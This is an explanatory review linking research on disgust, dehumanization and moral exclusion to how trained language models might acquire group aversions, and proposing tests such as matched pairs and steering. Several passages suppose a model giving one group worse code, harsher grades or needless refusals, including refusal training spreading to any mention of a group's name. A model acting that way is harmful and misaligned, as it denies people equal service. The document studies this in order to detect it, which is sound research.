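# Disgust, Dehumanization and Moral Exclusion: Evidence from People and from Trained AI Systems

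## Disgust, dehumanization and moral exclusion, and what an aversion is in a trained model

Disgust is revulsion that makes people avoid or expel something they feel is contaminating. Rotten meat and open sores provoke it, and many people also feel it toward other groups of people. Psychologists have found that people who feel disgust toward an outgroup (a group they do not belong to) tend to see its members as less than fully human. People who see a group this way are more willing to support harming it.

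Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, learn from vast amounts of human writing, including what people have written about groups that disgust them. Companies then train the models further to avoid certain topics and kinds of answer. This process might give a model something that works like disgust toward a group, which might then lead the model to treat that group worse. No known study follows this whole pathway in a model. The available evidence covers separate parts of it, and comparing those parts requires precise definitions.

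### Disgust and its false alarms

Psychologists first defined disgust in terms of food. Haidt (1997), in *Body psyche and culture*, quotes Rozin and Fallon's 1987 definition: "Revulsion at the prospect of (oral) incorporation of an offensive object." On their account, the offensive object is a contaminant, and even brief contact with it tends to make good food unacceptable. Someone who dislikes celery can pick it out of the soup and eat the rest, but someone who finds a cockroach in the soup sends back the bowl. Haidt adds that disgust guards against far more than harmful food, including other people.

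The usual explanation is the behavioral immune system, a proposed set of psychological mechanisms for avoiding infection. According to *The Behavioral Immune System (and Why It Matters)*, these mechanisms detect cues of nearby pathogens and trigger disease-related emotions and thoughts, which lead people to keep away. People can't see a virus, so detection relies on surface cues such as a rash or a cough, which healthy people can have too. *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* lists old age, obesity, facial birthmarks and disabilities among the harmless cues that trigger the same avoidance.

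Simple arithmetic shows why such a system would produce many false alarms. Suppose that a person loses 1 unit by avoiding a healthy stranger (a missed conversation or trade) and 99 units by approaching an infectious one. If *p* is the chance that the stranger is infectious, avoidance has the smaller expected loss when 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1 in 100. A person who follows this rule will avoid many healthy people. *Pathogens and Immigrants*, a critical appraisal of the theory as an account of ethnic prejudice, gives the same reasoning in words and compares the result to a food allergy.

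Terrizzi, Pond and colleagues (2023), in *How does disgust regulate social rejection?*, review evidence that these errors extend well beyond disease. People avoid eating fudge shaped like dog feces. People who worry a lot about infection remember seeing symptoms that were not there. Disgust and fear of disease are also associated with prejudice against foreigners, sexual minorities and obese people. Terrizzi and colleagues also argue that once a society has stigmatized a group, the group's label alone can raise worries about contamination. Language models encounter most groups as words, so this claim is the part of the human theory that applies to them most directly. But it is less certain than the fudge result because it rests on a theory of stigma. Most of the research in the field has also used Western college students, the majority of them white and female.

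### Kinds of dehumanization

Dehumanization means seeing a person or group as less than fully human. Some philosophers instead define it as treating people in a way that damages their humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) reports an objection from the philosopher David Livingstone Smith that this second definition doesn't distinguish clearly enough between dehumanization and the harms it causes. Researchers need that distinction to test whether how people see others affects how they treat them, and the first, psychological definition provides it.

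In *Dehumanization*, Haslam (2006) identifies two senses in which people understand "human". The first covers traits that separate humans from animals, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher reasoning. The second covers traits that people regard as the core of human nature, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and individual agency, whether or not animals share them. In three studies by Haslam and colleagues, participants rated personality traits on both senses, and the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively related across traits.

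Animalistic dehumanization denies people uniquely human traits and likens them to beasts or vermin, while mechanistic dehumanization denies them the core of human nature and likens them to objects or robots. Haslam proposes that the animalistic form goes with disgust and contempt, and the mechanistic form with indifference. This proposal draws on writing about genocide and racism and on the theory that people find reminders of their own animal nature disgusting. Disgust may lead someone to see a group as animals, but Haslam suggests that picturing people as animals may itself cause the disgust.

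Researchers also sort dehumanization by how openly people express it. Blatant dehumanization means openly and consciously rating a group as less than fully human. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure of it based on the picture of an ape-like figure turning by stages into an upright modern human. Participants use the picture to rate how evolved each group seems, from 0 to 100, and can easily tell what the question is about.

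Infrahumanization is a subtler form of dehumanization, in which people attribute fewer of the emotions they regard as uniquely human, such as remorse, nostalgia or hope, to an outgroup than to their own group, but attribute fear and anger to both equally. A participant asked which emotions a group feels would probably not guess the purpose of the questionnaire. The distinction between blatant and subtle measures also matters for models. Developers can easily train a model to answer that all groups are equally human, so asking it directly may reveal little about how it behaves when it writes a reference letter.

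Dehumanization and moral exclusion are both different from dislike. A chess player may detest a rival and still believe that the rival is intelligent, has feelings and has rights. People also dehumanize groups they don't dislike. In one experiment that Haslam describes, participants associated artists with animals and businesspeople with automata, though neither group is a usual target of prejudice. Kteily and colleagues cite a study in which Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people lower than their own group on human nature but higher on uniquely human traits. Ratings that reflected only liking would not show this pattern.

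Dehumanization is hard to measure separately from dislike. According to infrahumanization theory, people deny outgroups uniquely human emotions, both pleasant ones and unpleasant ones such as guilt. Dislike alone would not predict denying the unpleasant ones. But considerate people feel guilt, so dislike might also explain why people deny it to outgroups. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, found that the uniquely human emotions were also the kinder ones in 79.6% of 152 studies. This finding adds to a wider dispute over whether dehumanization is anything more than dislike.

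### Moral exclusion

Moral exclusion means treating a person or group as if moral rules and protections don't apply to them. In *Moral exclusion and injustice*, Opotow (1990) writes that people see those they exclude as nonentities, expendable or undeserving, so harming or exploiting them seems acceptable, or even just. Opotow meant the concept to cover cases from genocide to everyday discrimination.

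In Haslam's summary of the theory, dehumanization is one of several extreme forms of moral exclusion. Milder forms include condescension, psychological distance and what Opotow called a technical orientation, in which people focus on efficient routine and lose sight of those affected. These milder forms matter most for software that handles paperwork. People can also morally exclude others without doubting that they are human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which perpetrators often know that their victims can suffer but do not count the suffering as a reason against mistreating them.

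### The three links

Put together, these ideas form a pathway with three links:

1. A group cue sets off an aversion.
2. The aversion lowers the group's moral standing.
3. The lowered standing leads to worse treatment.

A letting agent reviewing applications for a flat might see that one applicant has given the address of a homeless shelter. The agent has never met this person, but the word "shelter" is a cue that triggers an aversion, a slight revulsion with thoughts of lice and dirty bedding. The aversion then lowers the applicant's standing with the agent, who starts to think that the applicant's time and hopes count for less and that the office rule of first come, first served does not really apply to them. Finally, the agent treats the applicant worse by putting the form at the bottom of the pile and never replying.

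The treatment in the example is quiet, as theory predicts. Terrizzi and colleagues report that disgust is associated with less physical aggression and more relational aggression, such as rejection. Researchers studying the effects of disgust should therefore look for ignored letters and careless work as well as open hostility.

Any step in the pathway can occur without the others. An agent may feel revulsion, recognize it as unfair and process the application like any other. Another may feel no revulsion but hold a settled belief that homeless people matter less. A third may have nothing against the applicant but follow a company rule that demands three payslips. The second and third agents may leave an applicant waiting as long as an agent who acts on disgust would, so an observer who sees only the unanswered application cannot tell which of them handled it. Likewise, evidence that a model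 treats a group badly supports the full pathway only if other evidence shows that an aversion came first and lowered the group's standing.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its first and longest training consists of predicting text. A program gives the model a passage in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the sum over the passage of

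−log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens).

Using natural logarithms, the loss increases by about 0.69 when the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and by about 4.6 when it gave that token a probability of 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, and which words tend to appear near which names.

At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Developers usually start by training the model to reproduce good replies from example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, people or automatic graders score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

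A model could learn an aversive association from hostile text about a group. If the group's name often appears near words such as "filth" and "infest", the model reduces its loss by assigning those words a higher probability after the name. At this point it has only learned how some people write, which it needs to recognize abuse. The training text also contains neutral and affectionate writing about most groups. The association becomes a problem if it affects unrelated work, such as grading an essay by a member of the group.

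Training a model to refuse certain topics could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer wants the model to decline political questions about a banned religious movement, and every training example that mentions the movement ends in a refusal. These examples fit a rule of declining political questions about the movement and a rule of holding back whenever its name appears equally well. Nothing in the data favors the narrower rule unless the developer adds examples of ordinary, helpful replies that mention the movement.

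Penalties in reinforcement learning can also generalize too widely. A grader often gives one score to a whole reply, so a low score makes everything in it less likely, including the harmless parts. If low-scoring replies mention one group more often than others, the model can learn to be cautious whenever that group is named. Training can also make a model treat a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm, as the behavioral immune system does. If a developer penalizes one missed dangerous request as heavily as 99 needless refusals, the model will score best by refusing any request with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

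The mechanics of training make all of these routes plausible. Only experiments can show whether any of them produces an aversion in practice.

### A working definition that does not depend on feeling

In general, an aversive association is a learned link between a cue, such as a group's name, and a negative response. In people the response includes a feeling. Nobody has an agreed way to establish whether a model feels anything, so for a model the definition has to rest on what an observer can measure. In behavior, a model shows an aversive association with a group when it meets all of these conditions:

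- The group's name changes the model's behavior on tasks where the group is irrelevant.
- The change is for the worse.
- The change holds across tasks of different kinds.

The basic tool for checking them is the matched-pair test, which gives a model the same task twice, changing only the group named, and compares the results. For example, a researcher might ask for a payroll program for a clinic that serves one group, then for the same program for a clinic that serves another. A single pair is weak evidence because a model's answers vary from run to run. If *Q*(*x*, *g*) is the average quality of many answers to task *x* when the prompt names group *g*, the gap is *Q*(*x*, comparison group) − *Q*(*x*, *g*). A gap that stays above zero over many tasks meets the condition that the change is for the worse. Quality can mean correct code, a fair grade or a reply instead of a refusal.

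Group membership is sometimes relevant to the task. A doctor who asks about an inherited disease should get an answer that depends on the patient's ancestry, and a difference there is no sign of aversion. A fair test also compares the group with others that appear about as seldom in the model's training text, because a model may do worse with any rare or unfamiliar name. Requiring the change to hold across tasks guards against mistaking a narrow rule for a general aversion. If a model declines to write jokes about a group but is otherwise as helpful as ever, its developers have probably taught it a policy about jokes. Worse code, harsher grades and shorter medical advice for the same group would be much harder to explain by such a policy.

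### Telling an aversion from a statistical bias

A model could satisfy the behavioral definition without having anything that resembles disgust. Suppose that in its training text, one group's essays usually receive low marks, its loan applications usually fail and its software projects usually look amateurish. The model might learn three separate correlations and, in each task, use the group's name as evidence about what comes next. The outcome would be unfair, but the model would only be using the name as a poor clue to the answer. An aversion would be a single negative response that the name triggers and that affects all three tasks.

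One way to tell them apart from behavior alone is to supply so much information that the name adds nothing, such as the complete essay and a detailed marking scheme. The bias should then shrink if the model was using the name as a clue, but persist if it comes from an aversion.

Stronger evidence has to come from inside the model. For each token it reads, a model produces long lists of numbers, which are its internal activity. Researchers can find directions in this activity that correspond to concepts, and they call the ones for emotion concepts emotion vectors. If a model has an aversion to a group, the same negative direction should become active at the group's name in a coding task, a grading task and a medical question, and the model should give worse treatment to groups that activate it more strongly.

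That correlation would not show that the disgust direction makes the model's work worse. The direction might become active because the model has learned that *other people* despise the group, and recognizing that prejudice may help the model avoid it. Researchers can help test the direction's effect by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activity while it runs to see how its output changes. If the direction is the cause, adding it during a task that names a neutral group should make the work worse in the same ways, and removing it when the prompt names the target group should close the gap.

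Even a successful steering experiment of this kind would link an aversion to worse treatment without testing whether the aversion lowers a group's moral standing, so moral standing needs its own measure. Researchers could ask the model to divide a scarce medicine between patients from two groups with identical needs, or to weigh identical complaints from members of each group, and see whether it gives one group's interests less weight. They could then reduce the aversive activity and check whether the weight recovers. If it stayed low, the model's poor treatment of the group would look more like the indifference that Haslam associates with mechanistic dehumanization than like disgust.

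## Experiments that test whether disgust makes people dehumanize a group

Psychologists have studied the first two links, whether a group cue leads to aversion and whether that aversion leads to lower standing, by showing people photographs and descriptions of groups and recording their reactions. Many of these experiments are small, and several measure disgust and dehumanization in the same session, so it is hard to tell which came first.

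### Homeless people and drug addicts in the brain scanner

Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, worked from the stereotype content model. According to this theory, people judge a group by whether it means well (warmth) and whether it can act on its intentions (competence), and each combination of the two judgments goes with a particular emotion. Harris and Fiske chose two groups for each combination:

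| Stereotype | Groups | Predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class Americans, American Olympic athletes | Pride |
| Warm, not competent | Elderly people, disabled people | Pity |
| Competent, not warm | Rich people, business professionals | Envy |
| Neither | Homeless people, drug addicts | Disgust |

They predicted that people would dehumanize only the groups in the last row. Ten Princeton undergraduates lay in a scanner and looked at 48 photographs of all the groups for six seconds each. After each photograph, they chose which of the four emotions they felt most. They chose disgust for the homeless people and drug addicts 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a second study, 12 students looked at objects that provoke the same emotions, such as an overflowing toilet and a sports car.

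The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which changes where brain cells are more active. Harris and Fiske focused mainly on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that becomes active in many tasks that involve thinking about people. Compared with a plain cross, photographs of the admired, pitied and envied groups raised activity there above the statistical threshold, but photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not. Those photographs did activate the left insula and the right amygdala, which other studies had linked to disgust and fear. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may perceive such groups as less than human.

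Insula activity is weak evidence of disgust because the insula becomes active in a very wide range of tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that it responds in 80% of moments when people feel disgust and in 40% of moments when they feel one of the other three emotions. If all four emotions are equally likely beforehand, seeing the insula respond raises the probability of disgust only from 25% to 40%. In Harris and Fiske's data, all four kinds of group activated the same area of the insula, and the envied groups, like the disgust groups, activated it more than the average of the rest. *The development and initial findings of a DISGUST scale* (2025) also cites research in which both anger and disgust activated the left insula, the side where Harris and Fiske found their result. The students' reports are better evidence that the photographs disgusted them.

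The prefrontal result is also less clear than it first seems. The disgust groups did produce a response, though a weaker one than the other groups. Its peak *t* value in the area that the other three kinds of group all activated was 2.79. With ten participants, that falls short of the 1% significance threshold that Harris and Fiske used (about 3.25) but would pass the more common 5% threshold (about 2.26). They also compared each kind of group with the average of the other three, and neither the disgust groups nor the pitied groups produced extra prefrontal activity. Yet the theory predicts that people dehumanize disgust groups, such as homeless people, but not pitied groups, such as elderly people.

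Even a complete absence of activity in the region would be only indirect evidence of dehumanization. A student who looks at a man asleep on a pavement may avoid thinking about his life because it is upsetting, without believing he is less than human. Harris and Fiske acknowledge that the region does more than process social information, and they present their results as findings for others to replicate and extend.

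*The good, the bad, and the in-between*, a later brain-scanning study, did not find the same pattern. It used repetition suppression, in which a brain area responds less when a second stimulus resembles the first. Its whole-brain analysis showed effects in the insula for the rich and the poor, but not for welfare recipients, who represented the low-warmth, low-competence category. The study was exploratory, and its method was too different for it to count as a direct replication. Reviewers still rely on the original finding. For example, *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) cites reduced prefrontal activity toward drug addicts and homeless people as evidence of dehumanization.

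### Assigning people to feel disgust

Homeless people differ from Olympic athletes in many ways besides the disgust they provoke, so comparing them cannot show that disgust causes dehumanization. A stronger test assigns the emotion at random. In *Disgust facilitates outgroup dehumanization*, Buckels and Trapnell (2013) randomly assigned 94 people to feel disgusted, sad or neutral. They also divided the participants into arbitrary groups, a method called the minimal group paradigm. Participants have no history with such groups and no stereotypes about them, so any difference in how they see them should come from the experiment.

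Buckels and Trapnell then used a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort items with two keys. In one round, a participant might press one key for outgroup members and animal words, and the other for ingroup members and human words. In another round, the pairings switch. Someone who is faster in the first round associates animals more closely with the outgroup than with the ingroup.

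Participants in all three conditions showed this bias, and the disgusted participants showed it most strongly. The sad participants did not differ from the neutral ones, so a bad mood alone does not explain the result. Because participants were randomly assigned to the conditions, the experiment is better evidence than the scanner study that disgust comes before dehumanization.

The study's abstract does not give an effect size, and the small sample limits what the result can show. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each had 31 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. A true difference of 0.2 would reach significance about 12% of the time, and the observed difference would then have to be at least 0.5, more than twice the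 true one. A significant result therefore gives some support for an effect of disgust but is a poor guide to its size.

The test score also combines two associations. A disgusted person could score higher by associating the outgroup with animals, their own group with humanity, or both, and only the first clearly lowers the outgroup's standing. The disgust in this experiment did not come from the outgroup, so Buckels and Trapnell tested whether disgust leads to dehumanization but not whether the outgroup causes disgust.

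They concluded that disgust has a unique capacity to foster dehumanization, but sadness was the only other negative emotion in the experiment. Anger would have been a harder comparison, because sad people tend not to feel hostile toward anyone. Dasgupta, DeSteno and colleagues (2009) included anger in a related series of experiments, *Fanning the flames of prejudice*, and found that disgust and anger both created implicit bias against unknown groups. With familiar groups, each emotion increased bias only where it fitted the stereotype. Disgust increased bias against gay people, and anger increased it against Arabs. These experiments measured prejudice, not dehumanization, but they give little reason to expect disgust to have a special effect on an arbitrary group.

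A failed replication also casts doubt on whether emotions reliably change how people see arbitrary groups. Dang, Ekim and colleagues (2020), in *Is there prejudice from thin air?*, repeated a 2004 experiment in which anger had produced automatic bias against a group that participants had only just learned about. They told 99 students in Sweden that they were "figure-oriented" because of how they saw ambiguous pictures, then used video clips and memories to make them angry, sad or neutral. The angry students reported more anger, but their reaction times showed no bias. The data from the angry condition were nearly four times as likely if there was no bias as if there was some.

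Dang and colleagues also let the students divide ten tokens between themselves, their own group, and a fund that helped their own group by taking money from the other one. On average the students gave 5.45 tokens to their group and 1.86 to the fund that harmed the other group, and anger made no significant difference. The experiment concerned anger and general liking, so it doesn't directly contradict Buckels and Trapnell. But it used a similar design with a similar number of people, and it did not reproduce the original effect.

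Using a real group avoids the problem of a missing stereotype. In *Disgusting Smells Cause Decreased Liking of Gay Men* (Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom, 2011), participants exposed to a foul smell reported less warmth toward gay men. The effect was equally strong among liberals and conservatives. Like the 2009 experiments, this one measured attitude, not dehumanization.

### Two kinds of disgust

In *The Body and Soul Emotion*, Valtorta and Volpato (2018) measured dehumanization and separated disgust at dirt from disgust at wrongdoing. They told 204 people that their taste in paintings had placed them in a group of de Chirico admirers. Each participant then read a short memory written by a member of either that group or a rival one. In every version, the writer approached a homeless person who was begging. The writer then either vomited because of the smell, stole the money that passersby had given,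 or donated 50 cents.

Participants associated an outgroup writer with words such as "virus" and "filth" after a story in which the writer vomited, and with words such as "beast" and "savage" after a story in which the writer stole. On a scale from 1 to 7, they wanted to keep their distance most from the writer who vomited (4.77, against 4.13 for the thief), but they were much more inclined to insult the thief (5.24, against 2.79).

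If physical disgust mostly makes people see a target as contagious, a questionnaire about animals may miss its main effect. But Valtorta and Volpato changed both what the writer did and how the reader felt. A reader may call a thief a savage because stealing from a beggar is cruel, whether or not the story disgusts them. To check that the theft story had worked, they asked about contempt and scorn, which differ from disgust. The story probably made many readers angry too.

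### Disgust, anger and fear measured together

Giner-Sorolla and Russell (2019), in *Not Just Disgust*, argue that earlier researchers linked disgust to dehumanization partly because they had not looked at other emotions. People liken some groups to disgusting animals such as rats, and others to mainly frightening ones such as wolves or sharks. Someone who sees a group as dangerous and without conscience might therefore think of its members as animals without being disgusted by them.

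In Study 1, 115 students at the University of Kent rated nine groups: terrorists, politicians who had made false expense claims, illegal immigrants, pedophiles, morbidly obese people, directors of pornography, a far-right party, "chavs" (a derogatory British term for working-class people) and students. They rated their anger, disgust, fear and contempt toward each group from 1 to 7. They also rated how well four animal words (mongrel, creature, beast and animal) and four human words (including "person" and "civilian") described each group.

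Study 2 repeated the procedure with 135 students and five of the groups. It dropped the contempt question and added four machine words such as "robot". In Study 3, 178 people recruited online each rated only one of four groups (terrorists, pedophiles, morbidly obese people or the politicians). They marked anger and disgust together on a five-by-five grid, which was meant to help them tell the two emotions apart.

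The table shows how strongly each emotion predicted the use of animal words when the analysis held the other emotions constant.

| Study | Disgust | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 115 students | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Study 2, 135 students | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Study 3, 178 people online | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.40 | Not in the analysis |

In the first row, a person who felt one point more disgust toward a group, with the same anger, fear and contempt, gave it an animal rating 0.30 points higher on average. The coefficient for contempt was zero. The figures for Study 3 are in standard deviations, so only their relative sizes are comparable with the other rows. Most coefficients fell slightly when the analysis controlled for how good or bad people thought each group was. Disgust remained significant in the first two studies, at 0.26 and 0.15, so general dislike does not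 fully explain its link with animal words.

For machine words, by contrast, only fear was a predictor in Study 2, with a coefficient of 0.22, while disgust and anger were close to zero. Haslam proposed that people feel indifferent toward those they see as machines. Giner-Sorolla and Russell's result suggests that this isn't always so. However, terrorists got the highest machine ratings in their research, and office workers whom an employer treats as cogs might well provoke indifference.

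The main difficulty is that people who feel disgust toward a group usually feel angry with it too. In the first two studies the correlation between the two emotions was 0.80, so anger could account for 64% of the variation in disgust (0.80 squared). The coefficients for disgust are estimated from the remaining 36%. In Study 3 the grid reduced the correlation to 0.64, and disgust no longer predicted dehumanization. But the participants, the measure and the number of groups each person rated had also changed, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

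People may also say "disgusted" when they mean "outraged". In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (2018), participants reported more disgust when a revolting act was also immoral, but brain scans suggested that the immorality added something closer to anger. This evidence is only suggestive because, like Harris and Fiske's, it relies on inferring mental states from brain activity.

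The ratings of particular groups support a role for anger. Morbidly obese people provoked more disgust than anger in Study 3, yet participants dehumanized them least, with an average animal rating of 2.61. Politicians who had cheated on their expenses scored 4.18, almost as high as pedophiles at 4.23. Most of the groups in these studies are people who have done something others condemn, so the results may not apply to groups that people are born into.

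### An invented group and mediation analysis

In an experiment (Study 4), Giner-Sorolla and Russell told 121 online participants, most of them white or Asian, about the Monroes, a social club that nobody had heard of. They randomly assigned each participant to read one of three descriptions. In the "abnormal" version, members often had sex with siblings and first cousins. In the "harmful" version, they damaged other people's property, and in the control version, they played sports.

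Participants gave the abnormal Monroes an average animal rating of 4.05 and the harmful Monroes 3.81, which was not a significant difference. The sports players averaged 2.58. The abnormal and harmful groups differed significantly in disgust and anger only when the analysis held the other emotions constant. The abnormal group then provoked more disgust (5.75 against 4.22) and the harmful group more anger (5.59 against 4.16). Machine ratings were about the same for all three groups.

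To find out whether the emotions explained the higher animal ratings, Giner-Sorolla and Russell used mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of one variable on another into a part that passes through a third variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Suppose that an experiment like theirs produced these averages, which are invented:

| Description | Disgust | Animal rating |
|---|---|---|
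| Sports club | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Abnormal group | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The description raises the animal rating by 1.5 points, which is the total effect. It raises disgust by 3 points. The analyst then compares people who read the *same* description and finds that each extra point of disgust goes with 0.4 points more on the animal rating. Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect effect:

3 × 0.4 = 1.2

The remaining 0.3 points are the direct effect, so on this analysis disgust accounts for 80% of the difference. To judge whether the indirect effect could be due to chance, analysts usually recalculate it on thousands of random resamples of the participants and check whether the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

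In Study 4, the description of the abnormal group had a significant indirect effect on animal ratings through disgust, but not through anger or fear. The description of the harmful group had a significant indirect effect through anger, but not through disgust or fear. The same pattern appeared when people rated how well human words described the Monroes. For the harmful group, however, the estimate for anger was within the margin of error for fear, so the study does not show that anger mattered more than fear.

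These results fit a sequence in which the descriptions caused the emotions and the emotions caused the dehumanization, but they don't prove that order. Readers were randomly assigned to descriptions, so the descriptions did cause the difference in disgust. But the second step of the calculation depends entirely on differences in disgust among readers of the same description, which were not randomly assigned.

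The invented numbers would also fit the reverse order, in which reading about the abnormal group makes people think of animals, and thinking of animals then disgusts them, as Haslam suggested can happen. If disgust and animal ratings vary equally among people who read the same description, each extra point on the animal rating also goes with 0.4 points more disgust. The indirect effect on disgust through the animal rating is then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points. This is a smaller share of the total effect on disgust (20% of 3 points), but comparing the shares can't establish which order is correct, because measuring one of the variables less accurately would change them.

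A third variable, such as strict views about sex, could also lead someone to report intense disgust at the Monroes and call them animals, without either response causing the other. Giner-Sorolla and Russell warn against drawing strong conclusions from mediation when people answer every question in one session. In Study 4 the blocks of questions came in random order, so some participants rated the Monroes as animals before they reported any emotion.

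Buckels and Trapnell avoided this problem by assigning the emotion itself at random, but the disgust they induced had nothing to do with the outgroup. In Study 4 the group provoked the disgust, but the experimenters didn't control how much each person felt. A stronger experiment would describe the same disgusting group to everyone, reduce disgust in a randomly chosen half of the participants, and test whether that half dehumanized the group less than the other half did.

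### How special disgust is

Some psychologists still give disgust a distinct role. In *Of Filthy Pigs and Subhuman Mongrels*, Hodson, Kteily and Hoffarth (2014) reviewed research on disgust and dehumanization. They concluded that disgust toward other groups helps explain bias that is not fully explained by ideology and related emotions, such as anxiety about meeting outsiders. This is compatible with Giner-Sorolla and Russell's results, in which disgust usually contributed separately from anger and fear.

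*Disgust as an essentialist emotion that signals nonviolent outgrouping* predicts that people who say a group disgusts them convey a belief that its members share a fixed, inborn nature. Anger is more often about something a group has done, and Giner-Sorolla and Russell suggest that anger is easier to change. If so, dehumanization that comes from disgust could last longer, even if anger produces just as much at first.

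People can also dehumanize a group simply because it seems different. *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 400 people were led to see an outgroup as either more or less different from their own group. Those led to see a greater difference increased their blatant dehumanization by 0.22 standard deviations more than the others did. An experiment the size of Buckels and Trapnell's would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

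Recent work with children suggests that results depend on the kind of dehumanization researchers measure. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* (2025) reports that children dehumanize peers who don't conform to gender norms. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) reports no sign that children deny such peers human emotions or traits. Both studies used a child's behavior as the trigger, so neither shows whether disgust was responsible.

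The evidence suggests that disgust is one of several causes of dehumanization. People who feel more disgust toward a group are usually more willing to liken its members to animals, but the evidence that disgust causes this comes from a few small experiments. Anger and fear often accompany disgust and may have the same effect. A researcher who finds that a language model gives a group lower standing should therefore test for internal activity related to anger and fear before attributing the result to something like disgust.

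## Disease threat and hostility to immigrants

According to the theory of the behavioral immune system, people react to foreigners as possible carriers of infection. If so, people who are more sensitive to the threat of disease should be more hostile to immigrants, and hostility should rise when an infection is spreading. Before 2020, psychologists tested the effect of disease threats mostly by showing participants pictures or stories about germs. The COVID-19 pandemic let them study this effect during a real outbreak.

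### Disgust at strangers

Hodson and Costello (2007), in *Interpersonal Disgust, Ideological Orientations, and Dehumanization as Predictors of Intergroup Attitudes*, found more negative attitudes toward immigrants, foreigners and socially deviant groups among people who would not wear a stranger's old coat, even a clean one, or sit on a seat still warm from a stranger. This remained true after controlling for how much people worried about catching a disease.

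Hodson and Costello then fitted a path model, which extends mediation analysis to several steps. In their model, disgust sensitivity affected attitudes toward immigrants only indirectly, through dehumanizing views of immigrants and through two ideologies. One was social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. The other was right-wing authoritarianism, which combines respect for tradition and authority with a wish to punish people who defy them.

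Like the Monroes' mediation analysis, the model assumes the direction of each step and cannot prove it. It also starts with a general trait, so it doesn't test whether immigrants themselves set off disgust.

Disgust predicted hostility even among people who worried equally about getting ill, which is awkward for a theory based on infection. A defender of the theory can reply that the behavioral immune system works through disgust and does not need conscious worry. Someone can recoil from a warm seat without thinking about viruses. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because people's beliefs about their own risk would no longer be evidence for or against it.

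### From Nazi propaganda to a survey about Chinese people

Landry, Ihm and Schooler (2021), in *Filthy Animals*, proposed more specifically that sensitivity to disease makes people feel disgust toward certain groups, and that this disgust makes them dehumanize those groups. They began with ten Nazi propaganda documents from 1936 to 1944, in which another team of psychologists had marked 171 dehumanizing passages about Jews. Landry and colleagues found that 105 of these (61%) likened Jews to a disease, a contaminant or a carrier of disease such as a rat. The most common term was "parasite", with 54 uses, followed by "poison" or "poisonous" with 21.

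The other team did not choose the documents to represent Nazi propaganda as a whole. It considered 171 passages few for more than 29,000 words, and suggested that dehumanization may have been less common in the Holocaust than people often assume. The count also does not measure what readers felt. A propagandist who calls people parasites may mean that they spread disease or that they live off other people's work, and the second accusation seems more likely to provoke anger than disgust. This ambiguity affects much of the result because "parasite" makes up about half of the 105 cases.

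Landry and colleagues then tested their sequence on living people, in a survey that began on March 13, 2020, the day President Trump declared the pandemic a national emergency. The final sample was 651 Americans, none of them Chinese American. Participants first answered 15 questions about disease, such as whether they catch any illness that is going around and whether they dislike writing with a pencil that someone else has chewed. They then responded to eight statements about feeling disgust toward Chinese people. Finally, they rated Chinese people and Americans on the Ascent of Man scale, a measure of blatant dehumanization that other researchers had linked to support for violence.

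People who were one standard deviation higher in disease sensitivity were 0.19 standard deviations higher in disgust toward Chinese people. People who were one standard deviation higher in disgust were 0.27 standard deviations higher in dehumanization. The analysis held constant general prejudice toward Chinese people, political attitudes and the ratings of Americans. The indirect effect of disease sensitivity on dehumanization is the product of the two steps:

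0.19 × 0.27 ≈ 0.05

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. One standard deviation on the dehumanization measure was about 19 points out of 100, so a person one standard deviation more sensitive to disease would rate Chinese people about one point lower by this route.

### The missing correlation

If sensitivity to disease leads people to dehumanize Chinese people, the two should be correlated. In this survey the correlation was 0.06, which is not significantly different from zero, and disease sensitivity accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in dehumanization.

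A positive indirect effect can exist without an overall effect if something else cancels it. In the survey, the direct effect of disease sensitivity, with disgust held constant, was −0.05 and just short of significance. Adding the two parts gives the total:

0.05 + (−0.05) = 0

Landry and colleagues found almost no overall effect of disease sensitivity on dehumanization, yet they describe their result as full mediation, meaning that disgust accounts for the whole effect. Their theory could still be right if disease sensitivity also reduces dehumanization in some other way. For example, people who often fall ill might sympathize with a group that others blame for an illness, but the survey did not test this.

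A simpler explanation is that the disgust score may combine fear of germs with hostility to Chinese people, even if the two are unrelated. One statement in the questionnaire described feeling disgusted if a Chinese person invaded the participant's personal space. In March 2020, someone afraid of germs might have agreed with this about a person of any nationality, but the survey did not ask the same questions about Americans. Someone hostile to Chinese people would also have agreed. Fear of germs would then predict the disgust score, and the disgust score would predict dehumanization, even if fear of germs had not led anyone to dehumanize others.

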